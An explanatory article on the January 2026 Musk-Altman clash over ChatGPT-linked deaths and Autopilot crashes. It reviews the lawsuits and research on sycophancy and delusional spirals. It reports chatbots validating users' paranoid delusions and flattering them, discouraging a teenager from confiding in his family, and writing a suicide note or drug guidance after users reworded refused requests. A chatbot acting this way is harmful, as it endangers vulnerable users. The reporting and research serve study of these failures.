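# The January 2026 exchange between Elon Musk and Sam Altman over ChatGPT-linked deaths and Tesla Autopilot fatalities

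## What did Musk and Altman say on X in January 2026?

In January 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman argued on X about deaths linked to each other's products. On 20 January Musk quoted a post that linked ChatGPT, the chatbot made by Altman's company, OpenAI, to nine deaths, and told his followers not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied the same day. He defended OpenAI's care for vulnerable users and wrote that more than 50 people had apparently died in crashes related to Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's car company, Tesla. He also alluded to "some of the Grok decisions", a reference to the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI.

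### The two men

Musk runs Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he owns X, formerly Twitter. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which he and Musk founded with others in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* dates their rift to 2017, when Musk proposed taking full control of the laboratory. Musk left its board in 2018 and started xAI as a rival in 2023. Fortune (2025) reports that he and OpenAI were fighting in court by 2024, and that when Musk later bid for the whole company, Altman jokingly offered to buy X instead. Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of defrauding him was still awaiting trial when the two clashed over the deaths.

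Musk and Altman were still quarrelling in July 2026, when *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described them as competitors for the lead in AI. Each man therefore had a commercial reason to criticize the other's product, whatever his other motives.

### ChatGPT, Grok and Autopilot

In 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers people's messages in ordinary language. OpenAI designed it to converse in a lifelike way and take follow-up questions, as PolitiFact explains, and in late 2025 it drew about 71% of all internet traffic to generative AI. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which, and that composes each new reply from the conversation so far. OpenAI can shape the replies through training and through safeguards, meaning any measures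 that keep a chatbot from harming a user, such as refusing a request, pointing to a crisis line or alerting a parent. Safeguards that are too strict make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, but if they are too loose, it may give a dangerous answer to someone who is ill.

Grok works the same way and can also generate images. xAI first promoted it as humorous, with the warning "Please don't use it if you hate humor." People use it on X, and Complex's *ChatGPT Murder-Suicide* notes that they also use it in Tesla's cars.

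Altman mentioned only Autopilot, the older of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems, which Tesla intended mainly for highways. The later one, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, handles most roads but, despite its name, still needs a driver. Both systems steer, brake and accelerate, while the human driver must watch the road and stays responsible for the car. This makes them Level 2 on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that needs no driver anywhere).

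People were arguing about the safety of this arrangement long before 2026. Fortune (2016) described the argument of critics, most prominently Google, that a car that drives itself most of the time is more dangerous than one with no steering wheel, because the driver easily forgets that he is the driver. Tesla argued the reverse in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), calling it "morally indefensible" to withhold its driver-assistance systems from more customers when, in its view, the data left no doubt that they save lives.

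### Musk's posts of 19 and 20 January

Musk's first post, reproduced by NDTV (2026), is dated Monday 19 January. He quoted someone else's post about a news report and wrote, "This is diabolical. OpenAI's ChatGPT convinced a guy to do a murder-suicide!" He added that a safe AI must be "maximally truthful-seeking and not pander to delusions".

The report concerned a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself, and whose family has sued OpenAI. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk attacks ChatGPT calling it 'diabolical'* (2026), the family alleges that ChatGPT's replies reinforced the man's paranoid beliefs over at least five months and contributed to the decisions that led to the two deaths. Musk made a somewhat stronger claim, stating as fact that ChatGPT had persuaded the man to kill his mother and himself.

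The second post Musk took up was by DogeDesigner, an X account whose owner Asianet Newsable describes as a "crypto-focused influencer". IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Leading to Deaths?* quotes the post, which was headed "BREAKING". DogeDesigner wrote that ChatGPT had been "linked to 9 deaths tied to its use", that in five of the cases its interactions were "alleged to have led to death by suicide", and that the dead included teenagers and adults.

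The post describes linked deaths, meaning deaths in which someone reports or alleges that use of a product played some part, whether or not anyone has shown a cause. DogeDesigner gave no source for the numbers, and IBTimes UK, drawing on other press coverage, reported that the claim could not be verified. The post was labeled "BREAKING," but the same two numbers appear in an earlier article by Maggie Harrison Dupré at the technology site Futurism, *ChatGPT Now Linked to Way More Deaths Than the Caffeinated Lemonade*, which counted nine publicly reported deaths tied to ChatGPT and five suicides among the cases then in court. Her article, or something derived from it, is therefore a likely source, though nothing in the post confirms this.

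On Tuesday 20 January, Musk quoted DogeDesigner's post and wrote above it, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." The comment itself is advice and contains no factual claim. By quoting the post, he shared its numbers with his followers with evident approval, but he added no figures or cases. He did not recommend Grok or any other chatbot as an alternative.

Several outlets then overstated what the post claimed. NDTV reported that it alleged ChatGPT "had caused nine deaths". Shaikh (2026), in *Sam Altman Slams Elon Musk, Tesla Over Autopilot Crash Deaths*, wrote that it held the model "responsible for multiple deaths". The Independent counted a murder-suicide among the nine, which may well be right, but DogeDesigner's text does not mention one. People who read only the press coverage could easily believe that someone had established that ChatGPT caused nine deaths.

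The outlets also disagree about the day. Singh (2026), in the Indian outlet NewsX, says the row began on Wednesday. The "diabolical" post is dated 19 January, and both the warning and Altman's answer are dated Tuesday, 20 January. Time zones may explain the discrepancy, since Tuesday afternoon in California is already Wednesday in India. NDTV reports that Altman answered "hours" after the warning.

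### Altman's reply

Altman quoted Musk's warning and added a reply of about 160 words. IBTimes UK and Complex both print the full reply, and their texts match.

Altman first accused Musk of inconsistency. "Sometimes you complain about ChatGPT being too restrictive", he wrote, but in cases like these Musk was calling it too relaxed. Musk's record partly supports this. In December 2022 Altman had complained on Twitter about users who got OpenAI's tools to give racist and sexist answers and then took offence at them. Musk replied that he opposed any filtering of ChatGPT's answers, Fortune (2023) reported, and he called the danger of training an AI to be "woke", by which he meant training it to lie, "deadly". In November 2023 Altman mocked Grok by using an OpenAI tool to make an imitation of it. Musk responded with a post supposedly written by Grok, which Fortune (2023) quotes as saying that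 humour was banned at OpenAI, "just like the many other subjects it censors".

Still, Musk's two sets of complaints are less contradictory than Altman made them sound. The earlier ones were about jokes and politics, while those in January 2026 were about a chatbot that agrees with a deluded user. Someone can consistently want a chatbot that jokes freely and also tells a paranoid man he is mistaken. Musk's remedy on 19 January, an AI that seeks the truth, even continues his 2022 complaint about an AI trained to lie. His opposition to *any* filters is hard to reconcile with his warning, because some of the safeguards that protect a person in crisis are filters.

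Altman then wrote that almost a billion people use ChatGPT and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states". He did not specify whether he meant users in a week, in a month or ever. OpenAI's own statistics support his claim about users' mental states. Dupré reports the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and calculates that this is about 1.2 million people out of around 800 million. With so many users, some will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does, so a count of deaths alone proves little about the product. But a weakness in the safeguards would also affect a very large number of people at risk.

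Altman called the deaths "tragic and complicated situations that deserve to be treated with respect" and wrote that OpenAI felt a "huge responsibility" to do the best it could. He did not dispute the figure of nine or call the claim misleading or false, but he did not accept it either. Calling the situations "complicated" suggests that a death has more than one cause, without committing OpenAI to a view of what ChatGPT contributed. One would expect such caution from the head of a company that was defending itself in court over several of these deaths. He then described a trade-off between protecting vulnerable users and "making sure our guardrails [safeguards] still allow all of our users to benefit". He offered no evidence that OpenAI had struck the balance well.

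In the second half of his reply, Altman counter-attacked: "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot". He cited no source, and "apparently" suggests that he got the number second-hand. "Related to" is as loose as DogeDesigner's "linked to", so both figures count linked deaths. NDTV's account of the exchange cited a 2024 report that connected Autopilot with nearly 1,000 crashes and over two dozen deaths, about half of Altman's figure. Altman added that he had ridden in a car using Autopilot only once, some time ago, and that his first thought was that it was "far from a safe thing for Tesla to ...". One ride in an older version of the system is thin evidence about its safety, and he presented it only as a first thought.

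Altman added, "I won't even start on some of the Grok decisions". Asianet Newsable took the remark as a reference to sexualised images that users had made with Grok. That is a reasonable guess, since California's attorney general had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter about such images four days earlier, but Altman didn't mention the images or say which decisions he meant.

Altman ended his reply by telling Musk, "You take 'every accusation is a confession' so far." The saying means that people accuse others of what they are doing themselves. The reply's most serious accusation, which Altman implied but did not state, was that Musk was describing his own product when he warned about one that kills its users.

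Musk did not appear to respond, according to Complex. NDTV mentions that he defended Autopilot as an improvement in safety, but it does not quote him or give a date, so he may not have been answering Altman. Neither outlet mentions a correction to any of the posts or a Community Note, which X users can add to give context to a misleading post.

### The claims that can be checked

Without the advice and the insults, six claims of fact remain. Musk made the first himself and passed on the second.

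| Who | Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | ChatGPT "convinced" a man to commit a murder-suicide | The man's conversations with ChatGPT and the history of his illness |
| DogeDesigner, quoted by Musk | There are nine deaths linked to ChatGPT, including five alleged to be suicides to which it led | The names and court filings behind the count |
| Altman | Musk has at other times called ChatGPT too restrictive | Musk's earlier posts |
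| Altman | Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, some of them perhaps in a fragile state | OpenAI's usage figures, with the period stated |
| Altman | More than 50 people have died in crashes related to Autopilot | Crash reports, case by case, showing whether the system was on |
| Altman | Autopilot was far from safe to release | Crash rates with and without the system, on similar roads |

Neither man gave a rate. Musk did not claim that people who use ChatGPT die more often than similar people who do not, and Altman made no such claim about drivers who use Autopilot. Altman answered Musk's figure of nine deaths linked to ChatGPT with a figure of 50 linked to Autopilot, but he did not write that Autopilot had killed more people.

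## Which deaths lay behind the figure of nine?

DogeDesigner never named the nine people. They were most likely Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, whose suicides had led to lawsuits against OpenAI, together with Alex Taylor, Suzanne Adams, her son Stein-Erik Soelberg and probably Sophie Rottenberg. This list assumes that the number came from Futurism. If so, it was about two months old when Musk shared it. By 20 January 2026, families, police and reporters had publicly linked at least twelve deaths to ChatGPT.

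### Where the number came from

DogeDesigner gave no source, and nobody appears to have published a list of nine names that matches the post.

The closest match is the Futurism article, written about a week after lawyers filed seven new suits against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. Dupré counted eight lawsuits, including the earlier one by Raine's parents, and five of the eight were over suicides. She then added the deaths of Taylor, Adams and Soelberg, which were known from newspaper reporting. That makes eight deaths, and the article's photo caption gives "at least eight", but her text gives nine without identifying the ninth person. She also misstated how Adams died, so the article is not a careful list of cases.

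Rottenberg is the best candidate for the ninth. Her mother had written about her in The New York Times in August 2025, three months before Dupré's article. A woman whose husband killed her in Readfield, Maine, is another possibility, though her case drew much less attention. Two other deaths became public too late to be counted, in January 2026, when Austin Gordon's mother sued OpenAI and SFGate reported on a 19-year-old's overdose.

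### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His father, Matthew, told the US Senate that September that the family had no idea Adam was suicidal. He recalled getting into Adam's phone about a week after the death, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, but the parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT (Raine, 2025).

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (Raine and Raine, 2025), quotes the chats at length. They say Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him when he was anxious. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods from January 2025, and that between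 22 March and 4 April he told it about four attempts.

Some of the most damaging exchanges concern his family. Adam wrote that only ChatGPT knew of his attempts. After he tried and failed to get his mother to notice an injury, ChatGPT told him, "You're not invisible to me." Three days later, it said it was "wise" not to open up to her about his pain. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in view so that someone would stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to. On 10 April he worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them "survival", and offered to help him write them a letter.

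The parents also cite figures from OpenAI's moderation system, which scores each message for risk. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The rate rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week in April. They add that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Adam 213 times. ChatGPT's count would include any replies urging him to call a suicide line, which weakens the comparison.

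OpenAI argued in court that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* (Mukesh, 2025) reports a lower number from The Washington Post, which analysed account data supplied by the family's lawyers and found 74 warnings against suicide, alongside 243 mentions of one particular method. The two counts may cover different things, since a suggestion to talk to a friend need not be a warning. Adam's parents concede that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources, but they and OpenAI disagree about the significance of everything else it wrote.

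OpenAI also told the court that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had looked for information on another AI platform and at least one website. The complaint supports the first point, quoting Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI said he got past ChatGPT's refusals by giving harmless reasons for his questions, but the parents had already quoted a reply in which ChatGPT itself brought up such a reason.

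OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him, but his father says the family did not know. Both accounts can be true if Adam only hinted at his state, as he seems to have done with his mother.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, OpenAI (2025) complained that the lawsuit used "selective portions" of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. According to the same page, the family had chosen by 17 December to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

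### Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg

On 5 August 2025, police checking the home of Suzanne Adams, 83, in Greenwich, Connecticut, found her and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, dead. Medical examiners ruled her death a homicide and his a suicide. Soelberg had worked in the technology industry until 2021 and had moved in with his mother after a divorce in 2018. Police reports describe alcohol problems, suicide threats and suicide attempts beginning in late 2018, about four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

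From October 2024, Soelberg posted videos of his chatbot conversations on Instagram and YouTube. He called ChatGPT "Bobby", considered it his best friend and expected to meet it again in the afterlife. In the published chats, it told him that his risk of delusion was "near zero". When he suspected that someone had tampered with a bottle of vodka, it agreed that the packaging fitted a covert attempt to kill him. It also accepted his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through the vents of his car. When he asked it to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it linked symbols there to his mother and a demon. When he suspected a printer of spying on him, it prompted him to test his mother's reaction. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who looked at the chats, recognized common psychotic themes of persecution in them.

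First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI in December 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusional thinking and built a world of conspiracies around him. OpenAI said it would review the filings and did not address the merits of the allegations.

The chats are good evidence that ChatGPT agreed with Soelberg's paranoid beliefs about his mother. Soelberg published them himself, so no lawyer selected them, although he may have left out replies in which ChatGPT doubted him. None of the published replies tells him to kill his mother or himself, so they do not show that ChatGPT "convinced" him to do so, as Musk stated.

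### The four deaths in the suits of November 2025

The seven suits filed on 6 November concerned four people who had died and three who had survived a crisis. Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the two legal groups that filed them, summarized each case. The summaries give the plaintiffs' side, and OpenAI said later that month only that it was reviewing the new filings. In all seven suits the lawyers blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They call the model dangerously sycophantic, meaning prone to agree with and flatter the user.

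Zane Shamblin, 23, had recently finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University. He began using ChatGPT as a study aid in October 2023. Early on, when he asked how it was doing, it replied that it was just a computer program without feelings. By 2025, the lawyers allege, it used slang and terms of endearment. On the night of 24 July 2025 he talked with it for more than four hours about his intention to die, and the transcript runs to 69 pages. According to the lawyers, it praised his goodbye note and answered his last message with "you did good".

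Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who lived in Georgia, asked ChatGPT dangerous questions on 1 June 2025, the day he died. The lawyers say ChatGPT hesitated at first, then answered when he gave an innocent reason. Much less is known about how it had responded to him before, because he had deleted most of his other conversations.

Joshua Enneking, 26, of Florida, had confided in ChatGPT about his gender identity, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He asked what would make its human reviewers report a chat, and it answered that they usually did so only for "imminent plans with specifics". On 3 August 2025 he described such a plan to it step by step. His family's lawyers say he waited hours for help that never came. If their account is accurate, ChatGPT had led him to expect an intervention that OpenAI was not going to make.

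Joe Ceccanti, 48, of Oregon, used ChatGPT to help plan a nature sanctuary with his wife. It began to answer as a sentient being called "SEL" and praised his theories about the cosmos. He stopped using it at his wife's request, had a breakdown and was hospitalized. He later started using it again and quit therapy. He died in August 2025. The lawyers write that a friend had helped him disconnect again before he died, so he may not have been using ChatGPT in his last days. They claim that ChatGPT caused the illness from which he died, which is harder to show from a transcript than a reply sent on the night of a death.

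### The other deaths public by January 2026

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Her parents learned months later that she had used instructions from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist named Harry. They gave NPR the log, which runs to nearly 1,800 pages. According to MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she used it mostly for recipes, job applications and other everyday tasks. When she mentioned suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT advised her to see a professional, make a safety plan and contact 988, the US crisis line. It twice refused to write a suicide note, then wrote one when she asked a third time.

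Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests more than to her state of mind, and that it never explored why she would not tell her therapist. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have confided in someone and might be alive. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. The family has not sued.

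Alex Taylor, 35, had been diagnosed with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. He came to believe that a conscious being named Juliet lived in ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. He died in a confrontation with police on 25 April 2025, and press reports classify his death as a suicide. According to those reports, ChatGPT's safeguards activated only when he wrote that he would die that day and that the police were coming.

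Austin Gordon was 40 when police found his body on 2 November 2025. His mother alleges that ChatGPT turned a children's book he had loved into a lullaby about his death. 404 Media reported that when he told ChatGPT he loved it on Valentine's Day 2024, to see how it would respond, it replied, "I appreciate you too," but by 2025 its reply had become "I love you too."

The 19-year-old, a Californian, died of an apparently accidental overdose in May 2025. He had long asked ChatGPT about drugs, and his family gave SFGate 18 months of logs. Particle's *Published Chat Logs Show ChatGPT Coached California Teen on Drug Use* describes how ChatGPT went from refusing to giving detailed guidance after he repeatedly reworded his questions. On the night he died, he asked whether a second drug would relieve nausea from the first, and ChatGPT told him it could help.

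On 19 February 2025, a man in Readfield killed his 32-year-old wife and injured his mother. A state forensic psychologist testified that the man had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. The testimony does not establish what ChatGPT wrote about her.

### How the total depends on the rule

These twelve deaths give quite different totals, depending on which of them one counts.

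| Rule | Total | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides in lawsuits by mid-November 2025 | 5 | Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Ceccanti |
| Suicides in lawsuits by 20 January 2026 | 6 | The same five and Gordon |
| All deaths in lawsuits by 20 January 2026 | 7 or 8 | Those six and Adams, with or without Soelberg |
| Futurism's count of November 2025 | 9 | The first five, Taylor, Adams, Soelberg and probably Rottenberg |
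| All users who died by suicide, by 20 January 2026 | 9 | The first five, Gordon, Rottenberg, Taylor, Soelberg |
| Suicides and killings by users | 11 | Those nine, Adams and the woman in Readfield |
| The same, with accidental deaths | 12 | Those eleven and the 19-year-old |
| The same, with attackers who only sought information | 13 | Those twelve and a soldier in Las Vegas |

The soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, killed himself on 1 January 2025, just before an explosion he had prepared went off outside a hotel. Nobody else died. Police said he had used ChatGPT to look up information about explosives and firearms.

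Two ways of counting give nine deaths. DogeDesigner could have counted every user who died by suicide up to January 2026, but six of those cases were then in court, and the post says five. Futurism's count gives both nine and five, so the post's "9 deaths" should not be read as nine suicides or nine ChatGPT users. Futurism's count includes Adams, and nothing suggests that she used ChatGPT.

All of these rules exclude deaths linked to other companies' chatbots, such as those of the US teenagers who died after long conversations with characters on Character.AI.

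### How strong the evidence is

A death can be called "linked" to ChatGPT on very little evidence. The table sorts the cases by the strongest public evidence for each, starting with the weakest.

| What the public evidence shows | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The person looked up information with ChatGPT | Livelsberger |
| The person used it heavily, and an expert described a delusion | The woman in Readfield |
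| The chats reportedly fed or went along with false beliefs | Taylor, Ceccanti, Soelberg and, through him, Adams |
| The chats show advice to seek help, and also a harmful reply | Rottenberg |
| The chats reportedly show encouragement or dangerous practical help | Raine, Shamblin, Lacey, Enneking, Gordon, the 19-year-old |

The last row contains the most serious allegations, but its evidence is not always the most reliable. In five of its six cases, the quotations reached the public mainly through lawyers seeking damages. The Washington Post wrote in late December 2025 that none of the cases had reached trial and that the users' full conversations were not public (quoted in Currier, 2025). Excerpts can give very different impressions of a long conversation. Raine's, for example, included both dozens of warnings and an offer to help with a farewell letter.

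Rottenberg's case is less damning and better documented. A news organization has the whole log, a psychologist with no part in a lawsuit has read it, and the family is not asking for money. The chatbot gave conventional advice many times and then, on the third request, wrote the note.

Even a complete log cannot settle whether ChatGPT caused a death, because it doesn't show what the person would have done without ChatGPT. Raine and Soelberg had both been suicidal years earlier. That makes it more plausible that they would have died anyway, but it also made them the people an encouraging reply could harm most. In most of these deaths, ChatGPT's published replies were bad ones to give someone in that person's condition, but their effect is unknown.

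### How the list has grown since

By late 2026, the count under the broadest rule in the table was at least 35 deaths. Of the 22 added since Musk's post, 16 were from attacks or alleged murders by people who had used ChatGPT, so most of the increase has little to do with the kind of case Musk was warning about.

The largest case is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which eight people died. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. Critics fault OpenAI for not passing on what it knew. The reports do not show that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI later changed its guidelines on when to notify the police.

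The shooting at Florida State University took place in April 2025 and killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, but ChatGPT's part in it drew wide attention only in 2026. Chat logs show ChatGPT answered practical questions from the accused gunman shortly before the shooting. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation, and Chabba's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026.

In three further cases, police or prosecutors say a suspect had asked ChatGPT questions. A woman in Seoul faces murder charges over the deaths of two men in January and February 2026, a man in Florida is accused of killing two doctoral students in April, and a Massachusetts teenager is charged with murdering his mother and younger brother in August. The teenager had asked for ideas and stories about killing his family. These six deaths show that people planning violence may consult a chatbot, as they might a search engine,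 but they are weak evidence that a chatbot made anyone violent.

The list of suicides has grown too. Police in Surat, India, said that two young women who died in March 2026 had used ChatGPT to look for information. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died that April, allege that ChatGPT's discussions of nihilism and death contributed to his suicide. In June a Canadian mother sued over the death of her 24-year-old daughter in 2025. A 29-year-old American woman who died in June 2025 also belongs on the list, because ChatGPT had reportedly convinced her that she was a prophet. More cases are likely. OpenAI reported in 2026 that a California court had joined a number of the suits into a single proceeding, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court they intended to file others.

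A 31-year-old Chinese woman living in Seattle died of an epileptic seizure in February 2026. She felt that her medication slowed her thinking and had asked ChatGPT about taking less. According to her chat logs, ChatGPT encouraged her and drew up a plan lasting several weeks, by the end of which she was taking none. Her parents sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it gave dangerous medical advice. A count limited to suicides and killings would exclude her death, although the link between ChatGPT's advice and her death is more direct than in many of the cases such a count includes.

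## How can conversations with a chatbot contribute to a death?

Researchers have proposed five ways this could happen. A chatbot may have learned to agree with people too readily. Its agreement may build up over a long conversation, and memory may carry a false belief into the next one. It may take the place of family and doctors. And it may give dangerous information to someone who finds a harmless-sounding way to ask. Several of these can occur in the same case. There is good evidence that chatbots behave in these ways, but much weaker evidence that this behaviour makes people ill or leads to their deaths.

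Most of the research concerns delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps despite evidence against them. They are a main symptom of psychosis, a state in which someone loses touch with reality. Journalists often call cases linked to chatbots "AI psychosis", but that is not a diagnosis.

### Training that rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users, even when they are wrong or unwell. The usual explanation starts with training on human approval. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) describes this training. Workers compare several answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The company trains a second system, a preference model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly with that model.

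*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes this mathematically. The preference model gives each answer y to a message x a score r(x, y). The predicted chance that people prefer y to another answer y′ is F(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where F rises with the difference between the scores. If people choose the agreeable answer slightly more than half the time, it gets the higher score. Training then repeatedly pushes the chatbot towards higher-scoring answers, so it can come to give agreeable answers much more often than people's slight preference would suggest. A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this effect.

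Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly people prefer agreeable answers. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in ratings by crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 points in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and only 1.5 points in a dataset with raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from people agreeing with true claims. But when users made false claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in the five-country data. Whether human approval teaches a model to flatter therefore depends on whom the company asks and what it asks them to judge.

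Companies can also use an AI to judge the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude to write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to follow such instructions wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for versions trained on the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values they expected to produce it. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

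### How agreement builds up in a conversation

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, including anything it said earlier to agree with the user. This might harden the user's belief.

A woman who has slept badly for a week writes that the man upstairs seems to start his washing machine whenever she comes home. The chatbot answers that this would unsettle anyone and that she is right to trust her instincts. She decides to keep a log, and the chatbot calls this a careful approach. A week later she reports that it happened on four of the seven days. The chatbot replies that this is hard to put down to chance, although neither of them knows how often the machine runs while she is out. She writes that he must know when she comes in, and the chatbot agrees that her log suggests he knows her movements. When she mentions that her sister thinks she is exhausted and should see a doctor,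 the chatbot replies that her sister means well but hasn't seen the log.

A friend might say any of these five things, but together they treat the woman's guess as a finding, and the last reply discounts the only person who offered another explanation. Suppose she first thought there was a 5% chance that the man was watching her, which is odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks each agreeable reply is twice as likely when he is watching as when he isn't, each one doubles the odds. After five replies they are 32 to 19, or about 63%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her either way, its replies contain no information about whether he is watching, and her estimate should still be 5%.

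*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief. Forcing the chatbot to be factual made this less common but did not eliminate it. In the example, a chatbot could still mislead the user by truthfully discussing the four matches and never mentioning the times the machine ran in an empty building.

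Real conversations show much cruder flattery than this. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. The researchers used an AI model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance. All 19 users came to treat the chatbot as sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have.

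Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed thoughts of violence towards others, in 82 messages, it discouraged violence in only 17% of cases. It encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases, according to the study's summary, although another passage gives the figure as 17%. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

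The logs alone do not show whether the user or the chatbot was driving the delusion. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using what appear to be almost the same logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later messages more likely to be delusional, and this effect fades with every turn.

| Influence of a delusional message | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) |
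|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A user's delusional message very strongly increased the odds that the chatbot would endorse a delusion, but this effect faded within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds of another delusional reply. A version of the statistical model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user fit the data much worse.

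These results suggest that chatbots do more than echo their users. They don't prove that the chatbots made anyone more delusional, because an illness worsening for other reasons could produce a similar pattern. The 19 people are also an unusual group, and most of the messages whose model is known came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Researchers can test chatbots without putting anyone at risk by inventing the user. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested fifteen models with a script of 30 daily messages from a stressed, isolated man who slides into psychosis. A clinical psychologist checked the script. One model, Claude Opus 4.1, ended the conversation instead of answering the last message. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 16 shorter scripts, half of which only imply the delusion or the danger. According to *DelusionEval* (2026), many models confirmed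 the delusions, and in one test it cites, every model reinforced them.

Newer models seem to do better. One rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another wrote that GPT-5 "de-escalated the user's more delusional impulses". But GPT-5 once redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. Some simulated users can react to what the chatbot writes, such as those in *AI Psychosis* (2026), which imitate real people's Reddit posts for 34 turns. These simulations show what a chatbot writes to someone who is becoming ill, but they can't show how it affects that person because the simulated users are software.

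### Memory that carries a belief forward

A chatbot without memory starts each conversation from scratch, so a deluded person has some chance of getting a different answer. Many chatbots now store a profile of the user or parts of earlier chats and add this material before the new message. In the invented example, the next conversation might begin with a note that the woman's neighbour monitors her.

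Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite wrongful agreement. Putting a short profile of the fictional user directly before the message raised wrongful agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. The researchers changed only the added text, so they can be confident that it caused the change in the replies. They did not measure whether anyone would believe those replies.

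Some users bring a delusion from one conversation into the next. One person in the 2026 study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. Several users feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and this fear seemed to contribute to delusions about AI developers.

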